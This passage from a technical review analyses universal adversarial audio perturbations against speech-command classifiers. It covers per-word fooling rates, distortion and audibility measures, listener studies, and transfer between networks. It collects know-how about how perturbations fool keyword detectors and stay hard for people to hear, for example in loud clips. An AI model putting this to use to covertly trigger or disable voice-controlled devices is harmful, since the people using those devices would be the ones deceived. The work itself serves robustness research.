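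The rate for a class's most effective target predicts its single-class fooling rate much better than the average over all eleven targets does. Across the twelve classes, the correlations are 0.86 for the most effective target and 0.66 for the average, or 0.79 and 0.64 without "silence". This makes sense because an untargeted attack on one class needs only one boundary that many of its clips can cross, so a word that is far from ten other classes can still be vulnerable if it is close to the eleventh.

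Both sets of figures come from the same network and the same test clips, so they are not independent. They also measure much the same thing, which is how easily a fixed sound moves clips over a class boundary. The correlation therefore traces a class's weakness to its nearest rival but does not explain why the two are close.

### Words that sound alike

The obvious reason for two words to be close is that they sound similar, and the two highest rates in the published figures fit this explanation. Perturbations that imitate "no" change the label of 72% of "go" clips, and those that imitate "go" change the label of 69% of "no" clips. The words have the same vowel and differ only in the first consonant, so a sound that disguises the consonant may be enough to change the label.

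"Up" and "off" also form a close pair, at 56% in each direction. Both are a short vowel followed by a voiceless consonant, though the consonants differ. "Left" and "right" are at 40% in each direction, and each is the other's most effective target. The most effective target for "yes" is "left", which has the same vowel.

Across all the commands, the effect of similarity is smaller. Of the 45 possible pairs, 14 share at least one speech sound, if "on", "off" and "stop" are counted as having the same vowel. By a rough calculation, the average fooling rate is 32% when source and target share a sound and 24% when they don't. Sharing a sound is a crude measure of similarity, though, and comparing the words' spectra might show a stronger effect.

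Similarity also can't explain why some pairs are so lopsided. Imitations of "stop" work on 58% of "up" clips, but imitations of "up" work on only 26% of "stop" clips, although the similarity between the two words is the same in both directions. Word length seems to matter. In 29 of the 31 pairs of commands with different numbers of speech sounds, moving the shorter word towards the longer one is easier than the reverse. The exceptions are "left" and "right", which are tied, and "right" and "stop", which go slightly the other way, at 7% and 10%.

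This pattern is very regular, but the 31 comparisons involve only ten words, so they are far from independent. The pattern might arise because a universal perturbation can add a trace of a sound to many recordings but can't cancel a sound that is already there. A faint hiss before "up" might resemble the start of "stop", but removing the start of "stop" would require a perturbation aligned with each speaker's voice.

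### Classes that do not fit

"Up" is one of Model A's most accurate classes, yet the imitations fool the model on 37% of its clips on average, and the perturbation made for "up" fools it on 75.5%. Accuracy on ordinary recordings reflects natural variation in how people say a word. Speakers rarely say "up" in a way that resembles "stop" or "off", so the network seldom confuses them. An artificial sound can move a clip in directions that natural speech never does, and the decision boundary may be close in one of them.

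"Yes", by contrast, is classified accurately, but its own perturbation fools 74.4% of its clips. It resists almost all the imitations, with rates between 7% and 18% for ten of the eleven targets and 43% for the other, "left". The boundary between "yes" and "left" therefore probably accounts for much of the vulnerability of "yes", which fits its higher fooling rates when "left" is the dominant class. It could also explain why the perturbation for the pair worked only on "yes".

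"Stop" is harder to explain. No imitation fools more than 26% of its clips, but its own perturbation fools 61.8%, the largest difference of any class. "Yes" has the second-largest difference, and these are the only two commands with an "s" sound. A perturbation made without speech may fail on words with that sound, while one found using real recordings of the word can still succeed. Two words are too few to test this idea.

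"Unknown" has by far the lowest accuracy, but six commands have higher single-class fooling rates. This may be because Model A already misclassifies the "unknown" clips that most resemble a command, so they don't count towards the fooling rate. For the remaining clips, the imitations succeed at fairly similar rates, from 26% for "silence" to 51% for "right". Mixed content would produce this pattern if different words in the class were close to different commands, although fooling rates for the individual words would be a much better test.

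### Which classes individual attacks reach

Attacking single clips is another way to find a word's closest rivals. In *Exploring Gaps in DeepFool in Search of More Effective Adversarial Perturbations*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano ran DeepFool on 500 training clips from each of the twelve classes, using a network of the same general design as Model A. For most classes, one or two wrong labels were clearly more common than the others. The explanation predicts this, since each word should have its own few close rivals.

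They also checked whether DeepFool was missing other nearby boundaries by trying, at every step, to move the clip the same distance towards each of the other classes. For most classes, about 30% of clips had at least one alternative direction that also changed the label, but fewer than 1% had one that led to a different wrong class. So one boundary may be much closer than the rest. But roughly 80% or more of these alternatives appeared in the last step, when the clip was already next to a boundary and almost any push would move it across. The test therefore provides little information about boundaries further away.

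The same experiment indirectly indicates how far each class is from its nearest boundary. In a second version of the search, which measured distance from the original clip, the share of "go" clips with an alternative direction was 9.2% at norm caps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. For "silence", it rose from 22.4% to 31.2% and then 41.2%. DeepFool stops when it reaches the cap, so the rise suggests that many "silence" clips needed a perturbation larger than 0.05, and often larger than 0.10, while nearly all "go" clips needed less than 0.05. The next largest rises were for "yes" (2.6 points) and "stop" (2.4 points), which are also the two command words the classifier recognizes most accurately.

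Most clips are very close to some decision boundary. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020), perturbations crafted for individual clips could change the label of 47.4% of clips with a norm of at most 0.005, a twentieth of the cap for the universal attacks. The figure rose to 62.8% at a norm of 0.01 and 92.5% at 0.1.

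That study mainly aimed to control the overall mix of wrong labels. For each source class, the method counts how many clips an attack can move to each target class within the distortion limit, then chooses targets at random with probabilities that produce the desired mix. Vadillo and colleagues tried 100 random mixes of the twelve labels. With a distortion limit of 0.1, two versions of the method kept the rank correlation between the requested and actual mixes above 0.80 while fooling over 92% of clips, close to the maximum for this kind of attack. Clips are therefore not strictly limited to the wrong classes they tend to move to.

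How strong the preference is depends partly on the attack. The study compared four methods:

- The Carlini and Wagner attack, with up to 1,000 optimisation steps, and projected gradient descent, with up to 30 smaller steps, could reach the wrong classes fairly evenly from every source class.
- The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, reached far fewer combinations of source and target, in an irregular pattern.
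- DeepFool, limited to 30 steps, would also have reached more classes with a higher limit.

Vadillo and colleagues warn that they did not match the settings of these attacks, so the comparison is not a fair ranking. Still, weak attacks seem to depend more than strong ones on which classes are close to each other.

In an earlier experiment that points the same way, *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) tried to turn 50 clips of each of the ten spoken commands into each of the nine other words. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts, so an attack on a single clip can usually turn it into another word, even one that sounds nothing like the original. A universal perturbation has to work on hundreds of clips at once, so it depends more on rival words that are close to most of them.

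### Confusion in images and other sounds

Individual attacks on images also tend to produce a class that the network had already ranked as likely. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) tested photographs from 365 classes and compared each wrong label with the network's original ranking. When DeepFool attacked the image network ResNet-50, 65.8% of the wrong labels had originally ranked second. With the fast gradient sign method, 41.1% had ranked second, and at least 58% had ranked between second and fifth.

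The same test could be run on Model A by checking whether fooled clips get the label that originally came second. The result might well differ for universal perturbations, because they send most clips to one class, whichever label came second. Gupta and colleagues found large differences in fooling rates between classes in VGG-16. These show that some image classes are weaker, but they are compatible with any of the four explanations.

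Evidence from other kinds of sound gives this explanation less support. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) tested individual attacks on classifiers of everyday sounds and found no obvious pairs of sounds that the networks confused. The wrong labels produced by DeepFool were concentrated in one class, "Tearing", much as those produced by universal perturbations for Model A are concentrated in "left". Similarity between pairs of sounds can't easily explain why clips from many classes are mislabelled as the same one.

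More recently, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined speech sounds directly in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*. They altered recordings of 109 speakers so that DeepSpeech, a system that transcribes whole sentences, transcribed them as 16 chosen phrases. They report that the perturbations tended to substitute consonants and to shift vowels towards a neutral, central sound. The consonant substitutions fit "no" and "go" well, since the two words differ by only one consonant.

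Their detailed results apply less well to keyword classifiers, because they measured whether a speaker-recognition model still identified the person talking, not whether a classifier got the word right. By that measure, short phrases and phrases rich in vowels were the most stable, and long phrases with many sounds like "s" and "sh" were the least. But on Model A, the short words "no" and "go" are the easiest to change, while "stop" and "yes" resist most imitations. Length also complicates the comparison, because making a model transcribe a recording as a long, unrelated sentence probably requires a larger change to the audio.

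Training data can move a detector's boundaries between similar phrases. Zhang, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *GraphemeAug*, trained a small detector for "Hey Google" and tested it on near misses such as "Hey Poogle", made by adding, removing or replacing letters. They scored how well it separated real keywords from other speech, using the area under a curve that compares missed keywords with false alarms, where 100% is perfect. The detector scored 99.65% on ordinary speech but 96.9% on near misses with three edits. When near misses replaced 10% of the negative training examples, the score on three-edit near misses rose to 98.8%, while the score on ordinary speech barely changed, at 99.63%.

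These near misses are different phrases with no added noise, so the experiment doesn't show that the detector became harder to attack. The original detector's training data also contained no such phrases, whereas Model A's contains many recordings of both "no" and "go", so more examples of the two words might help less. Retraining Model A with extra weight on that pair and then building new perturbations would show whether reducing ordinary confusion also lowers the fooling rate.

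## Does the ranking depend on how distortion and success are measured?

All four explanations start from the same ranking of the classes. That ranking is based on one cap on the perturbation's size, one definition of success and, for most figures, one published perturbation per class. On Model A, "silence" and "left" remain the hardest classes to fool under every alternative measure that can be checked with the published figures. The order of the other ten depends much more on how researchers measure and report the attack.

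### Peaks, averages and energy

The cap for Model A limits the L2 norm, while relative loudness compares only the highest peaks. Vadillo and Santana also use the mean level, because a single sharp peak can make a clip seem louder than it is. For a signal x with d samples:

mean level = 20 log₁₀((|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|) / d)

The perturbation's mean level minus the clip's gives a relative mean level, which is again more negative for a quieter perturbation.

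The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares average power, P. It can also be written as a ratio of L2 norms, as in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025):

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P(x) / P(v)) = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖v‖₂)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the clip. If every perturbation has a norm of 0.1, the SNR depends only on the clip's norm. It is 20 dB for a clip with a norm of 1 and 40 dB for a norm of 10. Speech that barely passed Warden's volume check could have a norm of about 0.5, which gives an SNR of about 14 dB.

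The measures can disagree about which of two attacks is quieter. Abdoli and colleagues built targeted universal perturbations for spoken commands with two methods. The iterative method had a slightly better SNR (27.4 dB compared with 26.7 dB), but its peaks were higher relative to the clips (−18.9 dB compared with −24.6 dB). Both attacks easily meet Abdoli and colleagues' rule of thumb, an SNR above 20 dB, but neither meets the −32 dB limit on relative loudness for Model A.

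### Where the −32 dB limit comes from

The limit comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), in which they made a speech-transcription system output phrases of their choice. Their perturbations had a mean relative loudness of −31 dB, which they compared to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. They meant the comparison as an illustration and acknowledged that the loudness measure might not be perfect.

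Neekhara and colleagues also made this comparison for a distortion of −32 dB, the level at which their universal perturbation succeeded on 89% of new recordings. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) made it for its own result of −33.96 dB. Vadillo and Santana later adopted −32 dB as the maximum acceptable distortion, so that limit did not come from a hearing test.

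Carlini and Wagner reported that 95% of their perturbations were between −15 and −45 dB. Abdoli and colleagues cite another study for the claim that people can tolerate perturbations in this range, even though the peak amplitude at −15 dB is about 30 times that at −45 dB.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested whether listeners could hear the perturbations. They judged a clean recording and one altered with Carlini and Wagner's method to be identical only 24% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same recording. For a newer attack that hides the perturbation under louder sounds, the figure was 76%.

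### Noise before and after the word

For Model A, most of the audible distortion is outside the spoken word. Vadillo and Santana split each clip into two parts. The vocal part is the continuous stretch from xₐ to x_b that contains about 95% of the clip's energy, measured as the sum of squared samples. The rest is the background part. This works well for a single word, but a sentence with long pauses would need a different method, and "silence" clips have no vocal part.

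In the vocal part, the single-class perturbations were below −32 dB for almost all clips, whether Vadillo and Santana compared peaks or mean levels. In the background part, the relative mean level was above −32 dB for the great majority of clips and above −20 dB for about half. At −20 dB, the perturbation's average amplitude is a tenth of the background's.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two classes. In the invented example below, an attacker adds the same perturbation to a spoken word and to a clip of steady noise.

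| Measure | Perturbation | Word | Steady noise | Result for word | Result for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.08 | −44 dB | −29 dB |
| Mean absolute value, whole clip | 0.00063 | 0.034 | 0.016 | −35 dB | −28 dB |
| L2 norm (gives the SNR) | 0.1 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 38 dB | 28 dB |
| Mean absolute value, background part | 0.00063 | 0.0035 | 0.016 | −15 dB | −28 dB |

By the first three measures, the perturbation is more prominent in the noise clip, but in the background part it is 13 dB more prominent around the word. So although "silence" is the only class that exceeds the limit on average when Vadillo and Santana compare peaks, its perturbation may not be the easiest to hear.

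Real clips show similar gaps. On the demonstration page *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, one recording has a relative loudness of −40 dB by its peaks but a relative mean level of −19 dB in the background part. Two others both have a relative loudness of −47 dB, but their background values are −25 and −35 dB.

### What listeners noticed

Vadillo and Santana also tested their single-class perturbations on 18 people. They grouped the clips by mean level into quiet (below 50 dB), medium (50 to 70 dB) and loud (above 70 dB), on a scale where the smallest step in a 16-bit recording is 0 dB. A noise-like perturbation at the cap has a mean level of about 26 dB, so it is less than 24 dB below a quiet clip but more than 44 dB below a loud one.

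Each person heard clips from only one group. In one part of the experiment, they listened to a clean clip and its perturbed version, then to one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Loudness of the clip | Correct answers | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 | 91.7% | 78–98% |
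| Loud | 20 of 36 | 55.6% | 38–72% |

A perturbation can therefore be obvious in a quiet recording and hard to notice in a loud one. The result for loud clips is consistent with guessing, but the test was too small to show that nobody could hear the difference. If people notice a perturbation in a share h of trials and guess in the rest, they are right in (1 + h)/2 of all trials, so the upper limit of 72% would mean they noticed it in 44% of trials.

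The participants also rated 216 clips for naturalness, from 1 (clearly contains an artificial sound) to 5 (clearly does not). They gave a 4 or 5 to 65.5% of clean clips and 33% of perturbed ones. Among quiet clips, 86.9% of the perturbed ones and 14.7% of the clean ones got a 1 or 2. Among loud clips, the perturbed ones got a 4 or 5 slightly more often than the clean ones.

Listeners could still understand the perturbed commands. They misidentified 4 of the 106 perturbed clips and 9 of the 110 clean ones.

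Only six people heard each loudness group, and two people heard each set of clips, so the 36 trials in a group are not fully independent and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The mix of words also differed between clean and perturbed clips. In the naturalness test, "down" appeared 22 times clean and twice perturbed, while "unknown" appeared twice clean and 20 times perturbed, so some of the difference in ratings could come from the words themselves. There are also too few clips to compare how audible the perturbation is in each class.

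A later version of the study had 36 participants, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021). It again found that people could hear perturbations that count as undetectable by the usual measures. Vadillo said different types of audio would probably need different measures, and that the problem was still unsolved.

### Perceptual measures in recent studies

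Studies from 2025 and 2026 often add an automatic estimate of what people would hear. Two common estimates, PESQ and STOI, compare the altered recording with the original. PESQ estimates how listeners would rate the sound quality, on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5. STOI estimates how easy the speech is to understand, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing how loudness rises and falls over short stretches of time.

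*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports both STOI and PESQ for about four hours of perturbed Polish speech with an SNR of 27 dB. The mean STOI was 0.97, so the speech was almost perfectly intelligible, but PESQ was only 3.0. The study attributes the loss of quality mainly to faint, steady noise in the pauses between words, which agrees with Vadillo and Santana's finding that perturbations are most prominent outside the vocal part.

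Perturbations with equal energy do not always sound equally bad. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared its perturbations with random noise of the same energy and found that the noise lowered PESQ scores more. The paper's explanation is that its perturbations avoided the highest and lowest frequencies. Two single-class perturbations for Model A could likewise have the same norm but differ in how audible they are.

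Some automatic scores match listeners' judgments better than others. In *Attacking UTMOS* (2026), fourteen people each rated 80 recordings, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with PESQ for individual recordings. STOI was less reliable in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), which tried to make speech-cleaning software output a chosen sentence. Some outputs scored above 0.5 for similarity to that sentence, although a listener could make out at most a faint, robotic trace of it. *DUAP* (2026), which studies universal attacks, reports both the SNR and a listener rating estimated by a neural network, so it doesn't rely on a single score.

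The search for a perturbation could also take audibility into account. *SafeSpeech* (2025), a tool that adds noise to recordings to prevent voice cloning, optimises STOI while generating the noise, because a limit on the norm does not fully represent human hearing. A similar search on Model A could find different perturbations from UAP-HC, and perhaps a different ranking of classes.

These studies use continuous speech, so they do not provide fooling rates for keyword classes at equal audibility. They suggest that all the rates would be lower if the perturbation had to be inaudible. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) notes that universal attacks on speech recognition still need perturbations large enough to degrade the audio. The denoising study found that imperceptible universal perturbations could reduce output quality only slightly. The ranking of classes might also change, because each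 class in Vadillo and Santana's rescaling experiment has its own curve of fooling rate against distortion, and two such curves can cross.

### Best perturbation, average perturbation and lost accuracy

The usual ranking uses whichever of five perturbations fooled the most training clips. The table below compares it with the average of all five. The last column is the average fooling rate multiplied by Model A's accuracy on unaltered clips, which gives roughly how many percentage points of accuracy the class loses. This estimate ignores any misclassified clips that the perturbation corrects.

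| Class | Best of five | Average of five | Accuracy lost, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 80.1% | 80.9% | 63 points |
| no | 83.8% | 79.4% | 59 points |
| up | 75.5% | 74.7% | 69 points |
| unknown | 73.1% | 73.5% | 49 points |
| off | 73.5% | 70.9% | 58 points |
| yes | 74.4% | 66.4% | 62 points |
| down | 65.5% | 64.5% | 52 points |
| stop | 61.8% | 57.3% | 54 points |
| right | 63.8% | 56.5% | 50 points |
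| on | 75.7% | 53.3% | 46 points |
| left | 49.7% | 40.6% | 36 points |
| silence | 19.5% | 19.6% | 20 points |

The keyword "on" moves the most, from third by its best perturbation to tenth by the average. Its other four perturbations fooled only about 48% of clips on average. Excluding "on" raises the rank correlation between the two orders from 0.76 to 0.95.

The average better reflects what one run of UAP-HC usually achieves, but the best result is closer to what an attacker could do. "On" is probably a vulnerable word for which the search often gets stuck. The ten later perturbations that targeted all twelve classes at once fooled between 41% and 60% of "on" clips, so a typical perturbation made only for "on" did no better than these. The same could be true of "left". If so, more trials might find a perturbation that fools well over half of its clips.

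Counting lost accuracy changes the order differently. "Up" comes first because Model A recognises 92% of its clips and so has more correct answers to lose. "Unknown" drops from fourth to ninth because the model already gets a third of its clips wrong. This measure is useful for judging how much an attack would harm a working device. Abdoli and colleagues, for example, report that their attacks reduced a speech-command model's accuracy to about 19%. The fooling rate is better for testing the explanations because it separates the perturbation's effect from mistakes the network already made.

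A −32 dB limit on relative loudness would change the ranking very little, because in the five-trial averages only "silence" often exceeds it. If clips within the limit were fooled as often as the rest, the share of clips both fooled and within the limit would be about 75% for "go", 74% for "no", 40% for "left" and 9% for "silence". A −32 dB limit on the mean level of the background part would be much stricter, since most clips exceed it.

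### Uncertainty in the rates

Small differences between classes may also be due to which recordings are in the test set. A fooling rate p measured on n clips has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 clips and a rate of 75%, this is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. The interval is slightly wider in practice because only correctly classified clips count toward n. Two classes with rates near 75% need to differ by at least 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

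Averaging five perturbations does not remove this uncertainty, because Vadillo and Santana tested all five on the same clips. Averaging does reduce the effect of luck in the search, which can be much larger than this uncertainty, as the results for "on" show. Under both ways of reporting, the fooling rates for "no" and "go" stay high and those for "left" and "silence" stay low. The exact order of the classes in between is too uncertain to support or rule out an explanation.

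The choice between best and average also affects the evidence for each explanation. A class's fooling rate correlates with its accuracy on unaltered clips at −0.60 for the best perturbations and −0.67 for the averages, or −0.43 and −0.55 without "silence". The averages therefore fit somewhat better with the idea that confused words are easier to fool, though the correlations without "silence" could still be due to chance. They fit less well with the idea that shorter words are easier to fool, because "on", with two speech sounds, has a lower average rate than "stop", with four.

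### The distortion figures for "left" and "up"

The published distortion figures for "left" and "up" may also be unreliable. In the 2019 study, mean relative loudness is −38.4 dB for "left" and −49.2 dB for "up", but the 2020 averages are −48.1 dB and −40.2 dB. The two values are nearly swapped, while the figures for the other ten classes differ by less than 4 dB between the studies.

The best perturbations for these words may really have been unusual, or one of the tables may have the two values swapped. Swapping them back would bring both words within 2 dB of their averages. Measuring the perturbations again would show which explanation is right.

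Whether the two values were switched matters for the loudness explanation. Among the eleven spoken classes, the correlation between relative loudness and fooling rate in the single-class attacks is −0.46 with the values as published in 2019 and +0.53 with the two values switched. Both correlations could be due to chance. But if the values were switched, "left" would have the quietest perturbation of all twelve classes, and part of its resistance to the single-class attack could come from that weak perturbation. The results for "silence" would not change, nor would those of the attack on all twelve classes, where every clip gets the same sound and "left" still resists.

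### Overlapping "silence" clips

The low rate for "silence" is very stable, but it may not apply to background noise in general. Warden assigned each word recording to the training, validation or test set by its file name, so each recording stays in one set. The noise clips labelled "silence" can overlap between sets, however, and *Enhancing Synthetic Training Data for Speech Commands* argues that researchers often ignore this when they compare models.

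Overlap could enlarge the margins and make "silence" look more resistant than it is. It could also help the attacker, because UAP-HC builds its perturbation from training clips that may resemble the test clips. But the perturbation for "silence" fooled only 23.8% of its own training clips, so overlap cannot have helped the attacker much.

The usual standard error of about 2 points is also too small for this class, because it treats the 406 correctly classified clips as independent. Clips from the same noise recording may tend to be fooled or not fooled together, in which case the number of recordings matters more than the number of clips. If there were six equally represented recordings and all the clips from each had the same outcome, the standard error would be about 16 points. "Silence" is clearly the hardest class to fool with these recordings, but testing whether that holds for other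 noise would require clips from new recordings.

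## Does the ranking hold for other models and other attacks?

The ranking of keyword classes also holds for a second trained network under the fully universal perturbation, but not under the single-class perturbations. Other research groups have attacked speech-command networks with higher success rates, but they rarely publish results for each word. It is therefore still unclear how much vulnerability depends on the word and how much on the particular trained network.

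### Model A's perturbations on Model B

Model B is a pretrained network from TensorFlow's download site. It has the same layers as Model A but different weights, and it calculates the MFCCs differently. It labels 82.5% of the standard test clips correctly. Vadillo and Santana added Model A's perturbations to the clips, rather than running UAP-HC on Model B, and counted how many of Model B's correct labels changed.

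The table shows the fooling rates on Model B. The columns headed "share of Model A's rate" show each rate divided by the same perturbation's rate on Model A.

| Class | Single-class perturbation | Share of Model A's rate | Fully universal perturbation | Share of Model A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 67.0% | 90% | 64.1% | 97% |
| off | 37.6% | 51% | 48.5% | 71% |
| go | 32.4% | 40% | 51.7% | 82% |
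| unknown | 31.4% | 43% | 49.3% | 80% |
| stop | 25.4% | 41% | 33.4% | 77% |
| left | 17.7% | 36% | 0.3% | – |
| right | 15.0% | 24% | 39.0% | 70% |
| down | 12.7% | 19% | 15.5% | 35% |
| silence | 12.6% | 64% | 35.5% | 190% |
| on | 9.2% | 12% | 28.2% | 49% |
| up | 8.0% | 11% | 50.3% | 81% |
| no | 7.2% | 9% | 51.2% | 77% |

The single-class perturbations lose most of their effect on Model B, where their average fooling rate over the twelve classes is 23%, compared with 66% on Model A. "No" goes from the most vulnerable class to the least vulnerable, as its fooling rate drops from 83.8% to 7.2% (24 of 334 clips). The perturbation for "yes" still works on 67.0% of clips.

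A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. The published rates give a correlation between the two networks of −0.13 for the single-class perturbations and 0.80 for the fully universal one, which is well above what chance would usually produce. Leaving out "left" and "silence", the two most resistant classes on Model A, lowers the fully universal correlation only to 0.75, so those two classes alone don't explain the agreement.

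### Why transfer is a weaker test than a new attack

A low fooling rate for a transferred perturbation does not show that a word is hard to fool on the second network. Let F_B(v, c) be the share of class c that a perturbation v fools on Model B, and let V_B(c) be the highest share that any perturbation within the cap could fool. For a perturbation v_A made on Model A, all we know is that:

V_B(c) ≥ F_B(v_A, c)

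A high transferred rate shows that the class is vulnerable on Model B, but a low one may only mean that the perturbation was too closely fitted to Model A. Such a fit is more likely because Vadillo and Santana published whichever of five perturbations worked best on Model A's training clips.

The results for pairs of classes show how misleading a low rate can be.

| Pair | Both classes together, Model B | First class | Second class |
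|---|---|---|---|
| no, go | 49.0% | 47.9% | 50.3% |
| silence, unknown | 32.2% | 21.6% | 40.7% |
| yes, left | 32.2% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| up, off | 31.9% | 34.1% | 29.4% |
| unknown, stop | 21.5% | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| no, up | 9.1% | 6.9% | 11.0% |

On Model A, the perturbation for "no" and "go" fools 72.5% of "no" clips, and the one for "no" and "up" fools 70.9%. On Model B, the rates are 47.9% and 6.9%. Both Model B rates are for the same word on the same network, so the difference must come from the perturbations. The perturbation for "no" alone fools 7.2% of "no" clips on Model B, but the fully universal one fools 51.2%, so the 7.2% underestimates how vulnerable the word is.

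A fairer comparison ranks the classes by their highest published rate on Model B, whichever perturbation achieved it. This ranking has a correlation of 0.62 with the single-class order on Model A, which is moderate evidence that the two networks have similar weak classes. But ten of the twelve highest rates come from the fully universal perturbation, so this comparison is not an independent second test.

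Running UAP-HC on Model B, and ideally on several more networks trained from different random starting weights, would be a much better test. If "no" and "go" ranked near the top each time, the reason would have to be the words, the recordings or the networks' shared design. If the order changed from one network to the next, chance in training would explain much of the ranking.

The direction of transfer may also matter. Abdoli and colleagues tested transfer between networks that classify environmental sounds. An untargeted perturbation made on one network, 1D CNN Gamma, fooled another, SincNet, on 69.8% of clips, but a perturbation made on SincNet fooled 1D CNN Gamma on only 17.0%. Results could also differ here if perturbations were made on Model B and tested on Model A.

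### Why some perturbations transfer better

Vadillo and Santana note that transfer generally improves as a perturbation covers more classes. They suggest that a sound that works on many classes relies less on the details of one network. The averages fit this pattern, but there are clear exceptions in both directions. The perturbation for "yes" covers one class and keeps nine tenths of its effect when transferred, while the one for "no" and "up" covers two and loses most of its effect.

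The class that a perturbation pushes clips towards may matter more. Three of the perturbations probably push clips towards "left": the one for "yes", the one for "yes" and "left" together, and the fully universal one. On Model B they fool 67.0%, 64.6% and 64.1% of "yes" clips, close to their rates on Model A. The last two also rarely fool "left" clips on either network. Of the 385 "left" clips that Model B classifies correctly, the perturbation for "yes" and "left" together fools none and the fully universal one fools one.

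"Left" is not immune on Model B, where its own perturbation fools 17.7% of clips, a higher rate than those for "no", "up" and "on". The near-zero rates therefore fit the idea that both networks associate similar sound patterns with "left". Such a similarity is easier to explain by the recordings than by accidents of training one network, though the shared architecture could also produce it. Vadillo and Santana did not publish the wrong labels that Model B gave, so the fooled clips may not have been labelled "left".

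The poor transfer of the perturbation for "no" could have a related cause. On Model A, "go" is very close to "no", so a perturbation trained only on "no" can work by pushing it across that one boundary, and small differences between the networks might make it fail. A perturbation that has to work on both words probably needs to push them towards a third class, which may require a broader pattern. A table of source and target labels on Model B would test this.

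### "Silence" on a less accurate network

"Silence" is the only class on which the fully universal perturbation fools Model B much more often than Model A. The rate rises from 18.7% on Model A to 35.5% on Model B, which is higher than the rates for "stop", "on" and "down". Model B recognises only 56.6% of "silence" clips without a perturbation, so its rate is based on those 231 clips, and the perturbation fools it on 82 of them.

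This result counts against the idea that background noise always resists universal perturbations. It fits the explanation based on existing confusions, since Model B often mistakes noise for speech. But the perturbation made specifically for "silence" gives conflicting evidence, because it fools only 12.6% of clips on Model B, fewer than on Model A.

Confusion also explains little about the other classes on Model B. The correlation between a class's accuracy on unaltered clips and its fooling rate under the fully universal perturbation is −0.13, or −0.26 without "silence". "Down" has a fairly low accuracy, 79.3%, but the perturbation fools only 15.5% of its clips. "Yes" has the highest fooling rate despite an accuracy of 91.2%. Perturbations made on Model B might show a stronger link, because they could exploit that network's own weak boundaries.

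### A stronger attack with results for every word

The most detailed results from another group come from *AdvPulse*, a 2020 study by Li, Wu and colleagues. They attacked TensorFlow's small convolutional network, the same general type as Model A. It was trained on only the ten command words and had an accuracy of 89.0%. Each perturbation lasted half a second and had to make the network mistake one particular word for another, wherever in the clip the perturbation was added. Li and colleagues published the success rate for each of the 90 combinations of source and target word.

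The rates range from 86.1% to 100%, with an average of 96.8%. The table below averages them by word.

| Word | Average success when this word is the source | Average success when this word is the target |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| left | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| no | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| up | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| on | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| yes | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| right | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| off | 95.9% | 94.1% |
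| down | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| go | 94.4% | 97.7% |

"Stop" and "left", the hardest words to fool on Model A, are the easiest here, while "go" is the hardest. The rank correlation with the single-class order on Model A is −0.27. This is weak evidence that the order has reversed, because the source words differ by only about five points. The 900,000 altered clips that Li and colleagues tested came from just 20 recordings of each word, each combined with the perturbation at 500 different moments, so five points corresponds to about one recording in 20.

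More importantly, the gaps almost disappear. A universal perturbation can evidently fool nearly every clip of "left" on this type of network. This supports the suspicion that the 49.7% on Model A partly reflects the limits of UAP-HC, which can get stuck. These perturbations also had a harder task in one respect, because each had to produce a particular wrong word, while UAP-HC succeeds with any wrong label.

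However, this comparison is seriously limited because the two attacks may have used very different amounts of distortion. Li and colleagues penalised large perturbations but set no fixed cap like the one for Model A. They measured their average SNR of 13.7 dB against the birdsong each perturbation was meant to resemble, not against the speech. If these perturbations were much louder, they could have pushed every word across a decision boundary, hiding differences that would appear at a lower volume.

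Some of the close pairs on Model A are also easy here. For "go", the most successful target was "no", at 99.7%, and changing "left" to "right" or "right" to "left" worked every time. But so many rates are near 100% that the results cannot show whether similar words are generally easier to confuse.

### Results by target word or overall

Abdoli and colleagues attacked a quite different network, the winner of a public speech-commands competition. It has 32 labels and takes the raw waveform as input instead of MFCCs. Their untargeted perturbations fooled it on 83.4% of test clips with the iterative method and 87.5% with the penalty method, which optimises the perturbation on small batches of clips. They did not publish a rate for each source word.

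They did publish targeted results for each target label, with success rates mostly between 82% and 91%. The penalty method reached 91.0% for "unknown", 85.1% for "left" and 84.2% for "no". "Left" was therefore hardly easier to reach than "no" on this network, whereas on Model A it was clearly the most effective class to imitate. Louder perturbations may explain part of the contrast. Relative to the clips, the untargeted penalty perturbation peaked about 15 dB higher than the fully universal perturbation for Model A.

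With the iterative method, the perturbation for the target "silence" was about 10 dB louder relative to the speech than the one for "stop" (an SNR of 21.6 dB for "silence" and 32.1 dB for "stop"). This is plausible, since an added sound can't remove the word already in the clip. On Model A, sounds made to imitate "silence" were also among the least effective.

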